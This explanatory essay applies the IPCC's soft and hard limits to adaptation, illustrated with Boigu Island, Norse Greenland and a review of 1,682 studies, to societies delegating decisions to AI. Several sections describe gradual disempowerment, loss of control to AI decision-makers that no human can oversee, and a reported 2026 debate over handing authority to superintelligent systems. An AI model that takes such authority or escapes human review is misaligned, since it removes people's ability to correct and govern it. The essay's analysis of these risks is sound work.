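# Soft and hard limits to adaptation: the IPCC's distinction and society's adjustment to AI

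## Climate adaptation, delegation to AI and why the two are compared

Soft and hard limits to adaptation are points at which adjusting to climate change can no longer protect something people value. At a soft limit, a workable response may exist, but the people who need it cannot get it. At a hard limit, no response would work. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science for governments, uses these terms. They may also help in thinking about societies that leave more and more tasks and decisions to artificial intelligence (AI) and could reach a point where they can neither adjust to the results nor take the decisions back.

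The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded the IPCC in 1988. Its authors review published research and judge what it supports, but the IPCC does no research of its own. Working Group I covers the physical science, Working Group II covers what climate change does to people and nature and how they can adapt, and Working Group III covers ways of cutting emissions. Working Group II's part of the Sixth Assessment Report (AR6), published in 2022, has 18 chapters and seven shorter papers. Most readers know it through the *Summary for Policymakers*, a digest that governments approve line by line.

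### Mitigation and adaptation

The IPCC's *Glossary* (2022) defines mitigation as human action to reduce emissions of greenhouse gases or to enlarge the sinks, such as forests, that absorb them. It defines adaptation as adjustment to the current or expected climate to reduce harm or gain some benefit. A country that closes its coal plants is mitigating, while a farmer who switches to a drought-tolerant crop is adapting, because the new crop reduces the harm from drought without addressing its cause.

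*Point of Departure and Key Concepts* (Ara Begum, Lempert and colleagues, 2022) describes the same division in terms of risk. Climate risk comes from hazards (such as floods or heatwaves), exposure (the people and things in their way) and vulnerability (how easily those people and things come to harm). Limiting greenhouse gases reduces the hazards, while adaptation reduces exposure and vulnerability.

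In *Can we adapt to all current and future climate impacts?*, an October 2024 briefing from Imperial College London, the climate researcher Emily Theokritoff argues that adaptation cannot replace emission cuts because it has limits. Beyond certain points, people suffer losses that no adjustment prevents, and further warming brings more people to those points. Ara Begum and colleagues likewise count emission cuts among the main factors that determine whether and when people reach a limit. Relying on adaptation alone is most tempting for sea level rise, because past emissions have already committed the world to decades of it and cuts made now bring little relief soon.

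### Five terms

A town where summers are getting hotter can illustrate the IPCC's terms for the ways adaptation falls short. Its people want to keep working outdoors without dying of heatstroke.

A *constraint*, also called a barrier, is an obstacle that makes adaptation harder but not impossible. The town wants a cooling centre, a public air-conditioned hall where workers can recover, but it is short of money and nobody on the council has planned one before.

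The town reaches a *soft limit* when there are ways to reduce the danger to a level its people will accept, but obstacles like these prevent it from using them. A grant to pay for such measures would move the limit. Theokritoff's briefing gives the same example of heatwaves causing more illness and death where a lack of funds rules out cooling centres.

At a *hard limit*, no adaptive action can avoid the danger, however much anyone spends. If heat and humidity rise so high that a working body cannot shed its heat, then shade, water and rest breaks no longer make outdoor work safe, and the town has to give up its goal.

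*Residual risk* is the risk that remains after people have tried to reduce it. Even with a well-run cooling centre, some workers will collapse before they get there.

*Maladaptation* is a response, usually well meant, that raises risk or shifts it onto others, now or later. Suppose the town subsidises air conditioners for homeowners instead. The machines blow hot air into the streets where the road crews work, and if their electricity comes from coal, they also add to global warming.

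### What the IPCC found

The IPCC's headline finding on limits to adaptation has three parts, each stated with high confidence. Some people have reached soft limits, which they could overcome if the constraints causing them, mainly financial, governance, institutional and policy constraints, were removed. Some ecosystems have reached hard limits. As the planet warms, more human and natural systems will reach soft or hard limits.

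The people at soft limits include households on low-lying coasts in Australasia and on small islands, and smallholder farmers in Central and South America, Africa, Europe and Asia (medium confidence). The ecosystems at or past hard limits include some warm-water coral reefs, coastal wetlands and rainforests, and some polar and mountain ecosystems (high confidence). For the future, the IPCC ties particular limits to levels of warming above the average of 1850–1900:

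| Warming | Projected limit | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1.5°C | Some measures that rely on ecosystems, such as wetlands that hold back floods, stop protecting people as the ecosystems reach hard limits | High |
| Above 1.5°C | Scarce fresh water becomes a potential hard limit for small islands and for regions that depend on glaciers and snowmelt | Medium |
| By 2°C | Soft limits for several staple crops in many growing areas, especially in the tropics | High |
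| By 3°C | Soft limits for some water management in many regions, and hard limits in parts of Europe | Medium |

The IPCC finds with high confidence that even effective adaptation does not prevent all losses, including before a limit is reached, and that the losses fall most heavily on the poorest.

The IPCC reports more evidence of maladaptation, across many sectors and regions, than it had for its previous assessment, completed in 2014. Maladaptive responses can produce lock-in and deepen existing inequalities (high confidence for both). In lock-in, past choices restrict what people can do next, so the risk becomes difficult and expensive to undo. A seawall, the standard example, protects people and property well in the short term, but unless it is part of a long-term plan, it can commit a community to staying where it is and leave more people and property exposed later (high confidence).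 With very high confidence, its top grade, the IPCC recommends planning flexibly, across sectors and with the people affected, and favoring timely steps that keep options open.

"High confidence" is one of five grades the IPCC uses, from very low to very high. IPCC authors choose a grade by weighing the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence for a statement, and how far researchers agree. The grade is a qualitative judgement and does not correspond to a percentage. The IPCC expresses probabilities on a separate likelihood scale, where "very likely" means 90 to 100 per cent. Working Group II mostly uses confidence because its evidence comes from many disciplines and much of it cannot be expressed as a probability.

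How much a confidence grade tells the reader depends on the claim it is attached to. "Some ecosystems have reached hard limits" is a modest claim, which can be held with high confidence while knowing little about which ecosystem comes next. *Key Risks across Sectors and Regions*, the underlying IPCC chapter, is more reserved than the headline. It finds high agreement but only medium evidence that limits exist across regions and sectors. It adds that much of this evidence concerns constraints that may lead to limits at some point, with little detail on how much environmental or social change that would take. The existence of limits seems well supported, but it is much less clear where they lie.

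The hard limits that the IPCC's headline finding lists as already reached are all in ecosystems, while most of those given for people are projections with medium confidence. The IPCC associates soft limits mainly with human systems, partly because people can act on the constraints they face. A society adjusting to AI is a human system, so the best-documented hard limits come from the systems least like it.

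### Delegation to AI

Delegation to AI means giving AI systems tasks or decisions that people or institutions used to handle. A programmer who once wrote code line by line now describes the program to an AI system, which writes the code. In some American courts, software scores a defendant's risk of reoffending. The judge still makes the ruling, but the software does part of the assessment behind it.

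Some writers on AI fear that AI could replace people in many small steps that add up to *gradual disempowerment*, the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state. They think this could happen even if no AI system seizes power and no one chooses the outcome.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024; revised January 2025) borrows a distinction from climate policy to separate two ways of reducing the harm that advanced AI may do. *Capability modification*, which the paper compares to climate mitigation, affects which AI capabilities developers build and who gets access to them, for instance by training a model to refuse dangerous requests or by releasing it in stages. *Adaptation* takes the capabilities and their spread as given and changes other things in society so that less harm follows.

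They argue for more adaptation because they think controlling AI at the source will not be enough. Training a model to a given level of performance keeps getting cheaper. They cite an estimate that OpenAI's GPT-3 required at least $4.6 million in computing costs in 2020, and a company's offer two years later to match its performance for a tenth of that. As costs fall, more and smaller groups can build risky systems, until a government would have to supervise even individual citizens to control them all. Safeguards also fail, since some developers leave them out and small teams can remove them from models whose parameters are public. Restrictions also block good uses along with bad ones. For example, a model trained without any virology can't help a bioterrorist with the subject, but it can't help a medical student with it either.

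The framework describes a chain of causes in which someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it in a way that could do harm, a first harm occurs, and wider damage follows. Adaptation can intervene at any of the last three steps, by *avoiding* the potentially harmful use, *defending* against the first harm or *remedying* the wider damage. Suppose a criminal tries to reach a company's secret files by sending its staff deceptive emails written with AI. The company can avoid the attack by making its employees' names and addresses harder to find. It can defend itself by training staff to spot such emails and by letting very few employees open the files. It can remedy a successful theft by planting false documents among the real ones in advance, so that the stolen files are worth less to a buyer.

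One of the paper's three worked examples, loss of control to AI decision-makers, is about delegation itself. It can happen without anyone intending harm. Institutions under pressure to cut costs rely more on AI systems that seem cheaper or better than human decision-makers. That reliance can then lead to further reliance. The work of more capable systems is harder for people to check, so institutions turn to AI auditors too. The first harm comes when AI alone makes high-stakes decisions on a large scale and no human can oversee them. To avoid this, Bernardi and colleagues suggest that regulators keep automation out of certain roles until the systems have proved trustworthy, much as they require trials of new drugs. Defences include mandatory human review and protection for whistleblowers. As a remedy, a government agency could remove harmful AI decision-makers from critical posts, on the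 model of antitrust enforcement.

To produce such responses, society has to keep repeating three steps: identify and assess the risks, identify and assess possible responses, then carry out the best ones and measure whether they work. The authors call the capacity to do this resilience. They expect it to be harder for AI than for climate change or smoking, because the technology changes quickly and the path from use to harm is often indirect. Even with smoking, decades passed between wide understanding of the harm and effective measures against it.

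The paper offers its responses as aids to brainstorming and makes no claim about their merits, so it is not evidence that any of them would work. The remedy for AI decision-makers looks the most doubtful. An agency can remove an AI system from a post only if someone else can do the job, and long reliance on the system may have left nobody able to do it. Bernardi and colleagues raise a related problem when they warn that some risks are path-dependent, so harm left unchecked even for a time could become permanent. But their framework classifies responses and has no category for the point at which no effective response remains.

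The IPCC's distinction between soft and hard limits to adaptation might help separate delegation to AI that can be reversed from delegation that cannot. Applying it to AI is an inference, because the IPCC defined these limits for climate change and its confidence ratings do not support claims about AI. If a hospital cannot do without its diagnostic AI because it has let its specialists go, the limit is soft if money and a few years of training might restore the choice. If nothing could restore it, the limit is hard, and the only protection would have been to stop delegating earlier. The comparison is strained because a firm that hands decisions to AI to keep up with its rivals adds to the change it is adjusting to, whereas a farmer who plants a hardier crop does not make the drought worse.

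The comparison raises the questions of whether the IPCC's distinctions identify where a society's adjustment to AI would fail, and what evidence would show that it had failed there.

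## What makes something a limit: an actor, a goal and a risk it will not accept

We can say that adjustment has failed only if we know who was adjusting and what they were trying to protect. The IPCC's definition of a limit includes both. It comes from *Limits to adaptation* (2013), a paper in *Nature Climate Change* by Dow, Berkhout, Preston and colleagues. *Limits to adaptation* considers limits from the position of an *actor*, such as a farmer, a town or a government. An actor reaches a limit when no adaptation available to it will keep a goal it values safe from an intolerable risk.

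### The edge of what people will tolerate

The risk researchers Andreas Klinke and Ortwin Renn sort risks into three classes, which *Understanding and Reducing Loss and Damage Associated with Adaptation Limits* (Dow and Berkhout, 2013) applies to climate change. A risk is *acceptable* if it is so low that nobody sees a need to reduce it further. It is *tolerable* if the activity that causes it is worth keeping, but people have to work to hold the risk down. It is *intolerable* if, despite that work, it breaches a norm that society has negotiated, such as safe drinking water, or destroys something people value, such as the continuity of their culture. Adaptation is the work of keeping a risk tolerable, and it reaches a limit when it can no longer do so.

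Dow and colleagues use rice farming as an example. Carbon Brief's *How much are we willing to adapt to climate change* gives the figures for Thailand, where harvests began to dip in the heat of 2011. Once nights are warmer than 26°C during pollination, each extra degree reduces the yield by about 10 per cent. Above 32 to 35°C, the varieties Thai farmers have do not pollinate at all.

A hypothetical family harvests 4 tonnes of rice when the nights stay at 26°C and needs 3 tonnes to eat and to pay off a seed loan. If each further degree cuts the harvest by 0.4 tonnes, the family runs short above 28.5°C. Planting earlier, so that the rice flowers before the hottest weeks, might let it cope with another degree. The neighbours grow the same rice in the same weather, but they can manage on 2 tonnes because their son sends money home, so they do not run short until the nights pass 31°C.

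For both families, the risk from warm nights is acceptable up to 26°C and tolerable above that as long as earlier planting or a loan covers the loss. They reach the limit at different temperatures because they need different amounts of rice. Once nights are too warm for the plant to pollinate, neither family can go on growing rice without a new variety.

Whether something is a limit also depends on the size of the actor. Richard Klein, a co-author of the paper, says in PreventionWeb's account of it that a limit may apply to a household, a community, a sector or a country. A province can lose its rice while the country is still far from a limit because it can buy rice abroad.

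According to Dow and Berkhout, an actor that reaches a limit can give up the goal that kept it in harm's way, for instance by leaving the coast, or fundamentally change its way of life. If it has no alternative, or will not give up the goal, it stays and its losses mount. For a farming household on an island whose fields are turning salty, what is lost depends on whether other work is available nearby. If it is, the household gives up farming but can stay in its community. Otherwise it may have to move, losing its community but perhaps finding better schools and health care.

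Dow and colleagues also draw on the case of the Norse settlements in Greenland, which *Norse Greenland settlement and limits to adaptation* (Dugmore, Keller and colleagues, 2009) examines. Norse farmers arrived in the late tenth century, kept cattle and sheep, hunted seals and sold walrus ivory to Europe. When the climate cooled, they came to rely less on their farms and more on the sea. This kept them going for generations, but by about the middle of the fifteenth century they were gone. Cold was not the only cause, since the ivory trade had declined too, and researchers still disagree about how much each cause mattered. Inuit hunters, however, lived through the same cold and stayed. Living in Greenland was therefore still possible, and the Norse reached a limit only if their goal was to live there as European livestock farmers.

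### Values, knowledge and culture

It is hard to establish now why the Norse did not live as the Inuit did, but their sense of who they were may be part of the reason. *Are there social limits to adaptation to climate change?* (2009), by W. Neil Adger and colleagues, makes the general argument that limits arise inside a society, from its ethics, knowledge, attitudes to risk and culture, as well as from biology, economics and engineering, where researchers had mostly looked for them.

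They argue that what counts as a limit depends on the goal of adaptation, which varies with people's values. Uncertainty about the future need not be a limit, because people can choose measures that work tolerably well in many possible futures. Individuals and groups often fail to take steps open to them, for example because they do not believe they are in danger. Decision-makers undervalue the loss of places and cultures, and so overlook limits that the people concerned have already reached.

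Dow and Berkhout also object that studies of sea level rise tend to count property, flooded land and displaced households because these are easy to count. Such figures are poor proxies for psychological stress, injustice in who bears the risk, or the loss of a community. A similar bias seems likely with AI, because an institution can easily measure the accuracy and cost of an automated decision but has no ready measure of what people lose when no human has considered their case.

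Adger and colleagues conclude that social limits can change because the values and knowledge behind them can change. This is encouraging if a stubborn prejudice is keeping people from a good option, but more awkward if the change is to the goal people set out to protect.

### The IPCC's two definitions

The IPCC soon adopted the actor-based definition. The six people who wrote *Limits to adaptation* all helped write Klein, Midgley and colleagues' *Adaptation Opportunities, Constraints, and Limits* (2014), the chapter on the subject in the Fifth Assessment Report. The chapter starts from the perspective of actors, who include individuals, communities, companies, charities and government agencies, according to the IPCC's *Climate Change 2014* (2014). AR6 kept the definition, in the IPCC's *Annex II Glossary* (2022) and in its *Annex I Glossary* for the report that sums up the whole assessment.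 The only real addition is that a limit can also concern a system's "needs", which allows for coral reefs and other things that have no goals.

In its chapter on key risks, the IPCC describes limits as "socially constructed" because they depend on what a society regards as reasonable risk and on the options it has. It calls a risk intolerable when no practicable or affordable measure would avoid unreasonable risk. This definition combines a value judgement about whether a harm is unreasonable with a factual question about whether anyone can afford to prevent it. Separating the two is useful for AI, because two people could agree on what it would cost to have a human check every automated decision and still disagree about whether leaving the decisions unchecked is unreasonable.

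Working Group III, which covers emission cuts, defined a limit without reference to an actor or a goal, at least in the draft glossary it sent to governments before publication. That glossary, the IPCC's *Annex I*, defines a limit as the change in climate at which adaptation can no longer prevent damaging impacts and further risk. Taken literally, this means the two rice-growing families have the same limit, as do the Norse and the Inuit.

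Defining a limit this way has the advantage that the limit can be stated as a temperature. The findings that tie limits to 1.5°C, 2°C or 3°C of warming are easiest to read in these terms. But they depend on an unstated assumption about goals, such as that farmers want to keep growing the same staple crops in the same places.

Applying the actor-based definition takes much more work, and few researchers have done it. Juhola, Bouwer and colleagues (2024), in *A new dynamic framework is required to assess adaptation limits*, note that the definition has gone largely unchallenged while research on social limits has made little progress in ten years. They cite a review of 1,682 papers on adaptation, of which about one per cent gave detailed information about soft or hard limits or about how limits relate to social or environmental change. The definition therefore gives people studying AI a sound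 set of questions, but ones that climate researchers have seldom answered for human societies.

### Who, what and how much for AI

Three invented cases show what the definition would require. In the first, a hospital uses an AI system to read its scans. Management wants to miss no more cancers than when radiologists read every scan, so it has radiologists re-read a random sample of 50 scans a day. This is adaptation as Dow and colleagues define it, an effort that keeps a worthwhile risk tolerable.

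Suppose the system misses a cancer in one scan out of 500, and a radiologist who re-reads that scan always finds it. With 200 scans a day, the system makes four such mistakes in ten days. The radiologists can expect to catch one, and three patients go home undiagnosed. If faster readings encourage doctors to order 1,000 scans a day, the system makes 20 mistakes in ten days. The radiologists can still expect to catch only one, which leaves 19 patients undiagnosed. The hospital now relies on the system more, relative to what its staff can check, although the system is no less accurate. The management may decide that the risk becomes intolerable somewhere between three and 19 undiagnosed patients, and if it cannot hire more radiologists, it has reached a limit.

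The other two cases are a court system whose judges use software to decide whom to jail before trial, and a government that leaves much of its administration to AI. Different actors see each case differently.

| Case | Actor | Goal | Risk the actor will not accept | What plays the part of warming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Management | No more missed cancers than before | A rise in missed cancers that staff cannot detect | Scans per radiologist |
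| Hospital | Patient | A doctor who can explain the diagnosis | Treatment that nobody on the staff can justify | Share of diagnoses no doctor has reviewed |
| Court system | Justice ministry | Short waits for a hearing | A backlog that keeps people in jail for months | Cases per judge |
| Court system | Defendant | A judge who gives reasons and hears objections | Jail on grounds that nobody can contest | Share of rulings that simply follow the software |
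| Electorate | Government in office | Public services that work | A breakdown in payments or permits | Claims per official |
| Electorate | Voters | The power to change policy by voting | Elections that no longer alter what the state does | Share of decisions that officials can neither explain nor overrule |

When judges adopt the software's recommendation without looking into it, they get through more cases, so the ministry moves further from its limit, but the defendant moves closer to one. Whether "the court system" has reached a limit to adjustment therefore depends on whose goal is at stake.

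The electorate is an even harder case because it is not one actor. Some voters would gladly give up a say in how the tax office works for a quicker refund, and others would not. Treating democracy as a system, as the IPCC's phrase about a system's needs allows, does not settle this disagreement. One can argue that a democracy needs voters to be able to change policy, whatever particular voters want, but citizens also disagree about what a democracy needs, whereas a reef's needs are a matter of biology.

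The last column of the table has no common unit. Global temperature is useful in climate research because scientists everywhere measure it in the same way, it affects hazards in every region, and no single farmer's response changes it noticeably. For AI, one could measure the computing power used to train a model, its test scores, the number of its users or the share of decisions it makes. These measures do not rise together, and a much more capable model changes little in a court that does not use it. Some are also under the actor's own control. A hospital's management decides how many scans to give to the AI system, but a patient cannot change that number, much as a farmer cannot change the weather. We therefore cannot yet say anything like "soft limits by 2°C" about AI, even roughly.

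### When people no longer want what they set out to protect

In its chapter on key risks, the IPCC says that an actor that has abandoned or transformed its goals has reached a limit to adaptation. It adds that goals may also change because a society's values change, which makes limits harder to assess. The chapter does not explain how to tell whether a goal changed because the actor reached a limit or because values changed.

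Whether an actor has reached a limit depends partly on how the goal is worded. The IPCC describes moving a community as transformational adaptation, which changes the basic attributes of a system, but also says that moving may mean giving up the aim of staying and so exceeding a limit. Residents of Boigu Island in Australia want to keep their way of life where they are, but their goal may have to become making a living somewhere safer. They would be adapting if their goal was always to make a living, but would have reached a limit if it was to make a living on Boigu. Wording matters in the same way for a court system. If the goal is "fair and prompt rulings", the system could still meet it after replacing every judge with AI, but it could not if the goal is "rulings by judges".

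Suppose that in twenty years most voters tell pollsters they would rather have AI set tax rates than elect people to do it. They may have changed their minds after watching AI set them well, or they may have stopped wanting a say because they no longer expected to have one.

Philosophers call that second kind of want an *adaptive preference*. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox that cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster objects to how the fox comes to this view. Its desire has shrunk, without its noticing, to fit what it can get, though it has learned nothing about the grapes. Elster contrasts the fox with people who deliberately train themselves to want less, as a Stoic might, and with people who learn from experience.

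Elster also suggests how to tell learning from mere adjustment. Someone who prefers the country, moves to the city and comes to prefer the city may have learned something about both. But if they prefer the country again as soon as they move back, their preference was only adjusting to where they lived. And if someone wants a thing when they are free to have the alternative, they cannot want it just because nothing else is available. The question for the voters is whether they would still choose AI if electing people to set taxes were a real option.

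Amartya Sen argues in *On Ethics and Economics* (1987) that people who have been poor or oppressed for a long time may learn to take pleasure in small mercies and limit their desires to what seems feasible. If they form these adaptive preferences, a welfare measure based on satisfaction will understate their deprivation. If Sen is right, a survey showing that people are content with AI decisions is weak evidence that they have lost nothing.

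In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum describes women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh, India, who were badly malnourished and had no reliable clean water. They seemed to feel no anger about this until they learned from a government programme that they were entitled to better, and then they began to demand it. Nussbaum concludes that governments should secure a list of *capabilities*, meaning real opportunities to do and be certain things, even for people who do not ask for them. The list includes taking part in political choices.

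Guaranteeing people an opportunity is different from making them use it. Someone who is fasting may eat as little as someone who is starving, but could choose to eat. Similarly, voters who leave tax rates to AI still have a say if they can take the decision back. However, their ability to take it back may fade if they don't use it, and that problem belongs with hard limits.

A serious objection is that people's wants always respond to their circumstances, often sensibly. Donald Bruckner's *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) argues that many such preferences are rational and worth acting on, and that the good ones differ from the bad in being endorsed by the person on reflection. Most people in rich countries, for example, don't want to grow their own food. Their great-grandparents might have thought this a dangerous loss of independence, but it would be odd to say that society has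 hit a limit. Calling every such change an adaptive preference also gives outsiders grounds to overrule people about their own lives.

Bruckner's test seems right for one person with time to think, but it works less well for a society over several generations. A voter who grew up after AI took over setting taxes may sincerely endorse the arrangement but have nothing to compare it with. Elster's test has the same problem, because such a voter has no earlier preference to go back to.

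### A floor beneath changing wants

One way out is to fix some goals in advance, so that falling short of them counts as a limit however people feel about it. Juhola and colleagues propose something close to this for climate change. They list four kinds of goal that adaptation should secure:

- basic needs, capabilities, human rights and welfare;
- the ecosystem functions that people need to survive;
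- financial, economic and technological capacities;
- rules of governance, including democracy and social justice.

They arrange these goals on a "sufficiency scale", which draws on theories of justice concerned with whether everyone has enough. The scale starts with meeting basic needs and protecting vital ecosystems, which any society ought to do. The well-being of society as a whole comes next, followed by democratic government. Researchers would choose indicators for each goal to see how close a society is to a limit. For democracy, the paper suggests existing indicators of civil rights, political participation and free elections.

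This approach is useful for AI because it doesn't judge limits by contentment alone. If AI runs the state and voters can change nothing, a limit may have been reached even if everyone is happy. But democracy is less clearly a minimum requirement than food or water. Juhola and colleagues place it at the far end of their scale and describe it as reaching beyond sufficiency, so it is not obvious that a lack of democracy is a limit in the same sense as hunger. They also concede that researchers have not agreed on thresholds, that different ways of weighting the indicators are likely to give very different results, and that the approach still needs thorough validation.

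The indicators that Juhola and colleagues name cover rights, participation and elections, so they could also miss the problem. A country could hold free elections with a high turnout while the winners had little influence over the AI systems that assess taxes, award benefits and draft laws. Its democracy scores might hardly change. Detecting the loss would require checking whether a change of government still changes what the state does, which none of these indicators covers.

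### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, leaders of several large AI companies argued publicly about whether people should give up decisions to AI at all. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees had reached a consensus that humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems (those far more capable than any person). Mills relied on unnamed people familiar with discussions inside the company, so it is hard to know how widely its staff share the view.

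Supporters of handing decisions over to AI say that once it can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any human, keeping those decisions in human hands is irrational and perhaps unethical. They compare it to driving: if the statistics show that driverless cars are safer, people ought to drive far less, or not at all. Mills also cites past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who told *The New York Times* in a February interview that people would really want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", and that society would need time to adapt. Amodei had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they decide worse.

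Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not be okay with a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wanted people to have agency over the future and called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Both care about whether people make the decisions, not only about whether the decisions turn out well.

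Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should answer to legitimate democratic processes and that society should never give up self-determination for efficiency or security. He compared the issue to the old argument about autocracy, saying that even if a dictator decided faster, that would not justify giving up self-rule. He also said the reporting had confused AI governing society with AI completing a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. A second article by Mills, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026), records his charge that rival executives repeat slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. Constantin's *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (2026) reported that Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed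 with Amodei. Axios stood by its story, and The Straits Times, in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026), noted that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks.

Under the IPCC's definition, the two sides protect different goals. One side wants to save lives, so it finds deaths that AI would have prevented intolerable, and human control may cause such deaths. The other wants people to govern themselves and will not accept losing the power to decide, even to a system that decides well. Amodei would use results to decide how tasks are done but keep politics under human self-rule. Castro is probably right that the executives disagree less than their language suggests, since Altman and Wang also sell systems that do more and more work on their own.

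It is hard to separate performing a task from governing, though. Software that scores one defendant is performing a task, but when judges follow its scores in thousands of cases, those scores in effect become the policy on who goes to jail, even if no legislature has voted to hand that policy over.

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Mills that it is extremely common for people who work on AI safety to expect a handover, and that only some of them think it good. Those who expect it and regret it are predicting a limit, because people would lose something they still wanted. Those who welcome it think people will, or should, come to want something else. Castro also reports a third outcome, feared by the historian Yuval Noah Harari, in which nobody understands finance, politics or science any more within five to 20 years. Without that understanding, people could not judge whether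 to want their decisions back.

Opposition to AI decisions could fade because the decisions prove good, because people give up hope of changing them, or because nobody remembers making them. A poll taken afterwards might find the same level of support in each case. Amodei's remark about needing time to adapt is compatible with all three.

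## Soft limits: when removable obstacles block every option

At a soft limit, people still want what they set out to protect, but obstacles block every way of protecting it. Each obstacle may look small, and someone with more money or power could often remove it. The IPCC's main example of how such obstacles add up is Boigu, a very low-lying island off the northern tip of Australia, close to Papua New Guinea.

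### How obstacles add up on Boigu Island

*Identification of limits and barriers to climate change adaptation* (McNamara, Westoby and Smithers, 2017) studies how Indigenous communities on two islands in the Torres Strait experience climate change, and the IPCC based its example on this work. At high tide the sea gets past the old seawall and drains on Boigu, so residents have raised their houses to stay there. But salt water remains on the ground long after a flood, wearing away infrastructure, making the soil saltier and endangering health.

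The community has hardly any higher ground to move its buildings to, and it lacks the money, equipment and trained people to build stronger sea defences and better drains. It is left with measures that already fall short. As the sea keeps rising, the remaining risk becomes more than anyone could reasonably ask the residents to bear, and the community reaches a soft limit.

Money and engineers would lift that limit. If the sea then rises far enough to weaken the new defences, and the community again cannot get what it needs, it reaches another soft limit. In the last stage of the IPCC's example, the obstacles remain, nobody builds anything more, and worsening floods make Boigu uninhabitable. The IPCC calls this a hard limit because no option would then let the residents keep their way of life there.

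The limit is hard only if the goal is to stay. But the IPCC notes how strongly the residents resist leaving, and for some of them, making a living elsewhere would not make up for having to leave. Pabai Pabai, a community leader who sued the Australian government over climate change, told the court that if he had to leave, "I will become nobody. I will have no identity."

In the IPCC's example, years of inaction also precede the hard limit. An island can become uninhabitable because the sea rises above any defence engineers could build, or because it rises above the defences a government was willing to fund in time. Only emission cuts would have kept the island habitable in the first case, but a larger budget would have kept people there for longer in the second. The IPCC's example doesn't separate the two cases, although its chapter does say that whether soft limits become hard depends largely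 on actors' ability to overcome such constraints.

### What happened to the seawall

Boigu's seawall shows that a known option can remain unaffordable for years. *Inundation Management on Saibai, Boigu and Iama Islands*, a 2012 draft by the engineering firm AECOM, already listed the main works for Boigu: a wall shaped to throw waves back, a higher earth bank and repairs to the drains. The regional council had A$19 million from the state of Queensland for walls on several islands, and in late 2011 it asked the federal government for another A$5 million. That money arrived in 2014 but was not enough, so the two governments each added A$20 million. Even this did not pay for all the planned walls.

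Meanwhile, The Guardian's *'The island is being eaten'* (2017) reported that an existing seawall on Boigu was failing and that roads were washing into the sea. The Queensland Government's *Seawall complete to protect Boigu Island from the impacts of climate change* (2022) reported that the new seawall, 1,022 metres long, was ready in April 2022. With a higher bank and better drains, it cost A$15 million. It was ready ten years after the engineers' draft and six months after the IPCC's final draft, which describes Boigu without these works.

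Lack of money explains only part of the delay. *Limits to climate change adaptation for low-lying communities in the Torres Strait* (McNamara, Smithers and colleagues, 2011), an earlier report on the same research, found that islanders had lower incomes and fewer services than people in mainland centres, but that money and human resources did not seem to limit them. Many combined government support with what they harvested from nature. This finding seems to contradict the IPCC, probably because the two describe different actors. A household with enough to live on may still be unable to build a kilometre of seawall.

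In *Pabai v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2025), Justice Michael Wigney of the Federal Court of Australia found that the funding fell short mainly because of cost overruns and how the council ran the project. So skill at managing large works was also scarce.

The islanders could not use the law to speed up adaptation. Pabai Pabai and Paul Kabai, an elder from the nearby island of Saibai, argued that the federal government had a legal duty to take reasonable care over adaptation, including providing predictable and sufficient money for the seawalls. Wigney accepted that climate change was ravaging the islands but rejected the claim. Australian negligence law leaves matters of core policy to politics, including how local, state and federal governments share responsibility for adaptation and how they spend public money. Wigney told the islanders that their only real recourse was advocacy,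 protest and the ballot box. Cosoleto (2026), in *Appeal puts climate duty of care back in the spotlight*, reported in July 2026 that the two men were taking the case back to court.

None of this makes the island higher. NCCARF's *Limits to Climate Change Adaptation for Two Low-lying Communities* (2012), a factsheet from an Australian research body, calls Boigu's lack of elevation a very acute limit and contrasts it with Erub, a volcanic island where people have more room to move uphill. The Nelson Meers Foundation, an Australian charitable foundation, writes that climate scientists testified in the case that Boigu and Saibai would very likely be uninhabitable in less than 25 years if emissions continue on their current course. If they are right, the wall has given the community more time before it reaches its next limit.

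The IPCC concludes from cases like this one, with high confidence, that constraints which may each look straightforward to deal with together produce soft limits that are difficult to overcome. These limits can also tighten as the damage continues. In Bangladesh, where rivers erode farmland, wealthier families change their crops and planting times, but poorer ones cannot get the credit to do so and rely on kitchen gardens and a few animals, which do not support them. Each loss then leaves a family with less to spend on the next response.

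### What 1,682 studies recorded

The IPCC's figures on constraints and limits come from a systematic review, a survey of research that follows fixed rules for finding and reading studies. The reviewers searched three databases for work on how people adapt to climate change and found 48,816 articles. They judged the titles and abstracts of 4,500 by hand and used the results to train a machine-learning program, which screened the other 44,316. This left 2,032 articles. The reviewers discarded 350 that had too little data or were not really empirical, and at least two people read and coded each of the remaining 1,682.

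At first 1,362 of these appeared to discuss constraints or limits. A second reading removed 123, many of which had only described the limitations of their own methods. The reviewers graded the other 1,239 by how closely they dealt with limits:

| Content of the article | Articles | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints, with no link to a limit | 941 | 76% |
| Constraints that lead to a limit, in general terms | 289 | 23% |
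| A limit in detail, with some account of the social or environmental change that might bring it on | 9 | 1% |

The reviewers also asked whether people could overcome the obstacles that each article described. In 78 per cent of the articles they could, which the reviewers associate with soft limits. In 1 per cent they could not, which points to hard limits, and 21 per cent described a mixture. Most of the 1,239 articles describe only an obstacle of a kind that might lead to a soft limit, so the 78 per cent is not the share of studies that found one.

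The obstacles are mostly political and financial. Averaged across types of actor, 54 per cent of articles mention problems of governance, institutions or policy and 49 per cent mention money, while only 13 per cent mention physical obstacles and 10 per cent biological ones. Most of the articles (81 per cent) list more than one obstacle. Nearly a third of those about small islands list four or more, whereas 43 per cent of those about Europe list just one.

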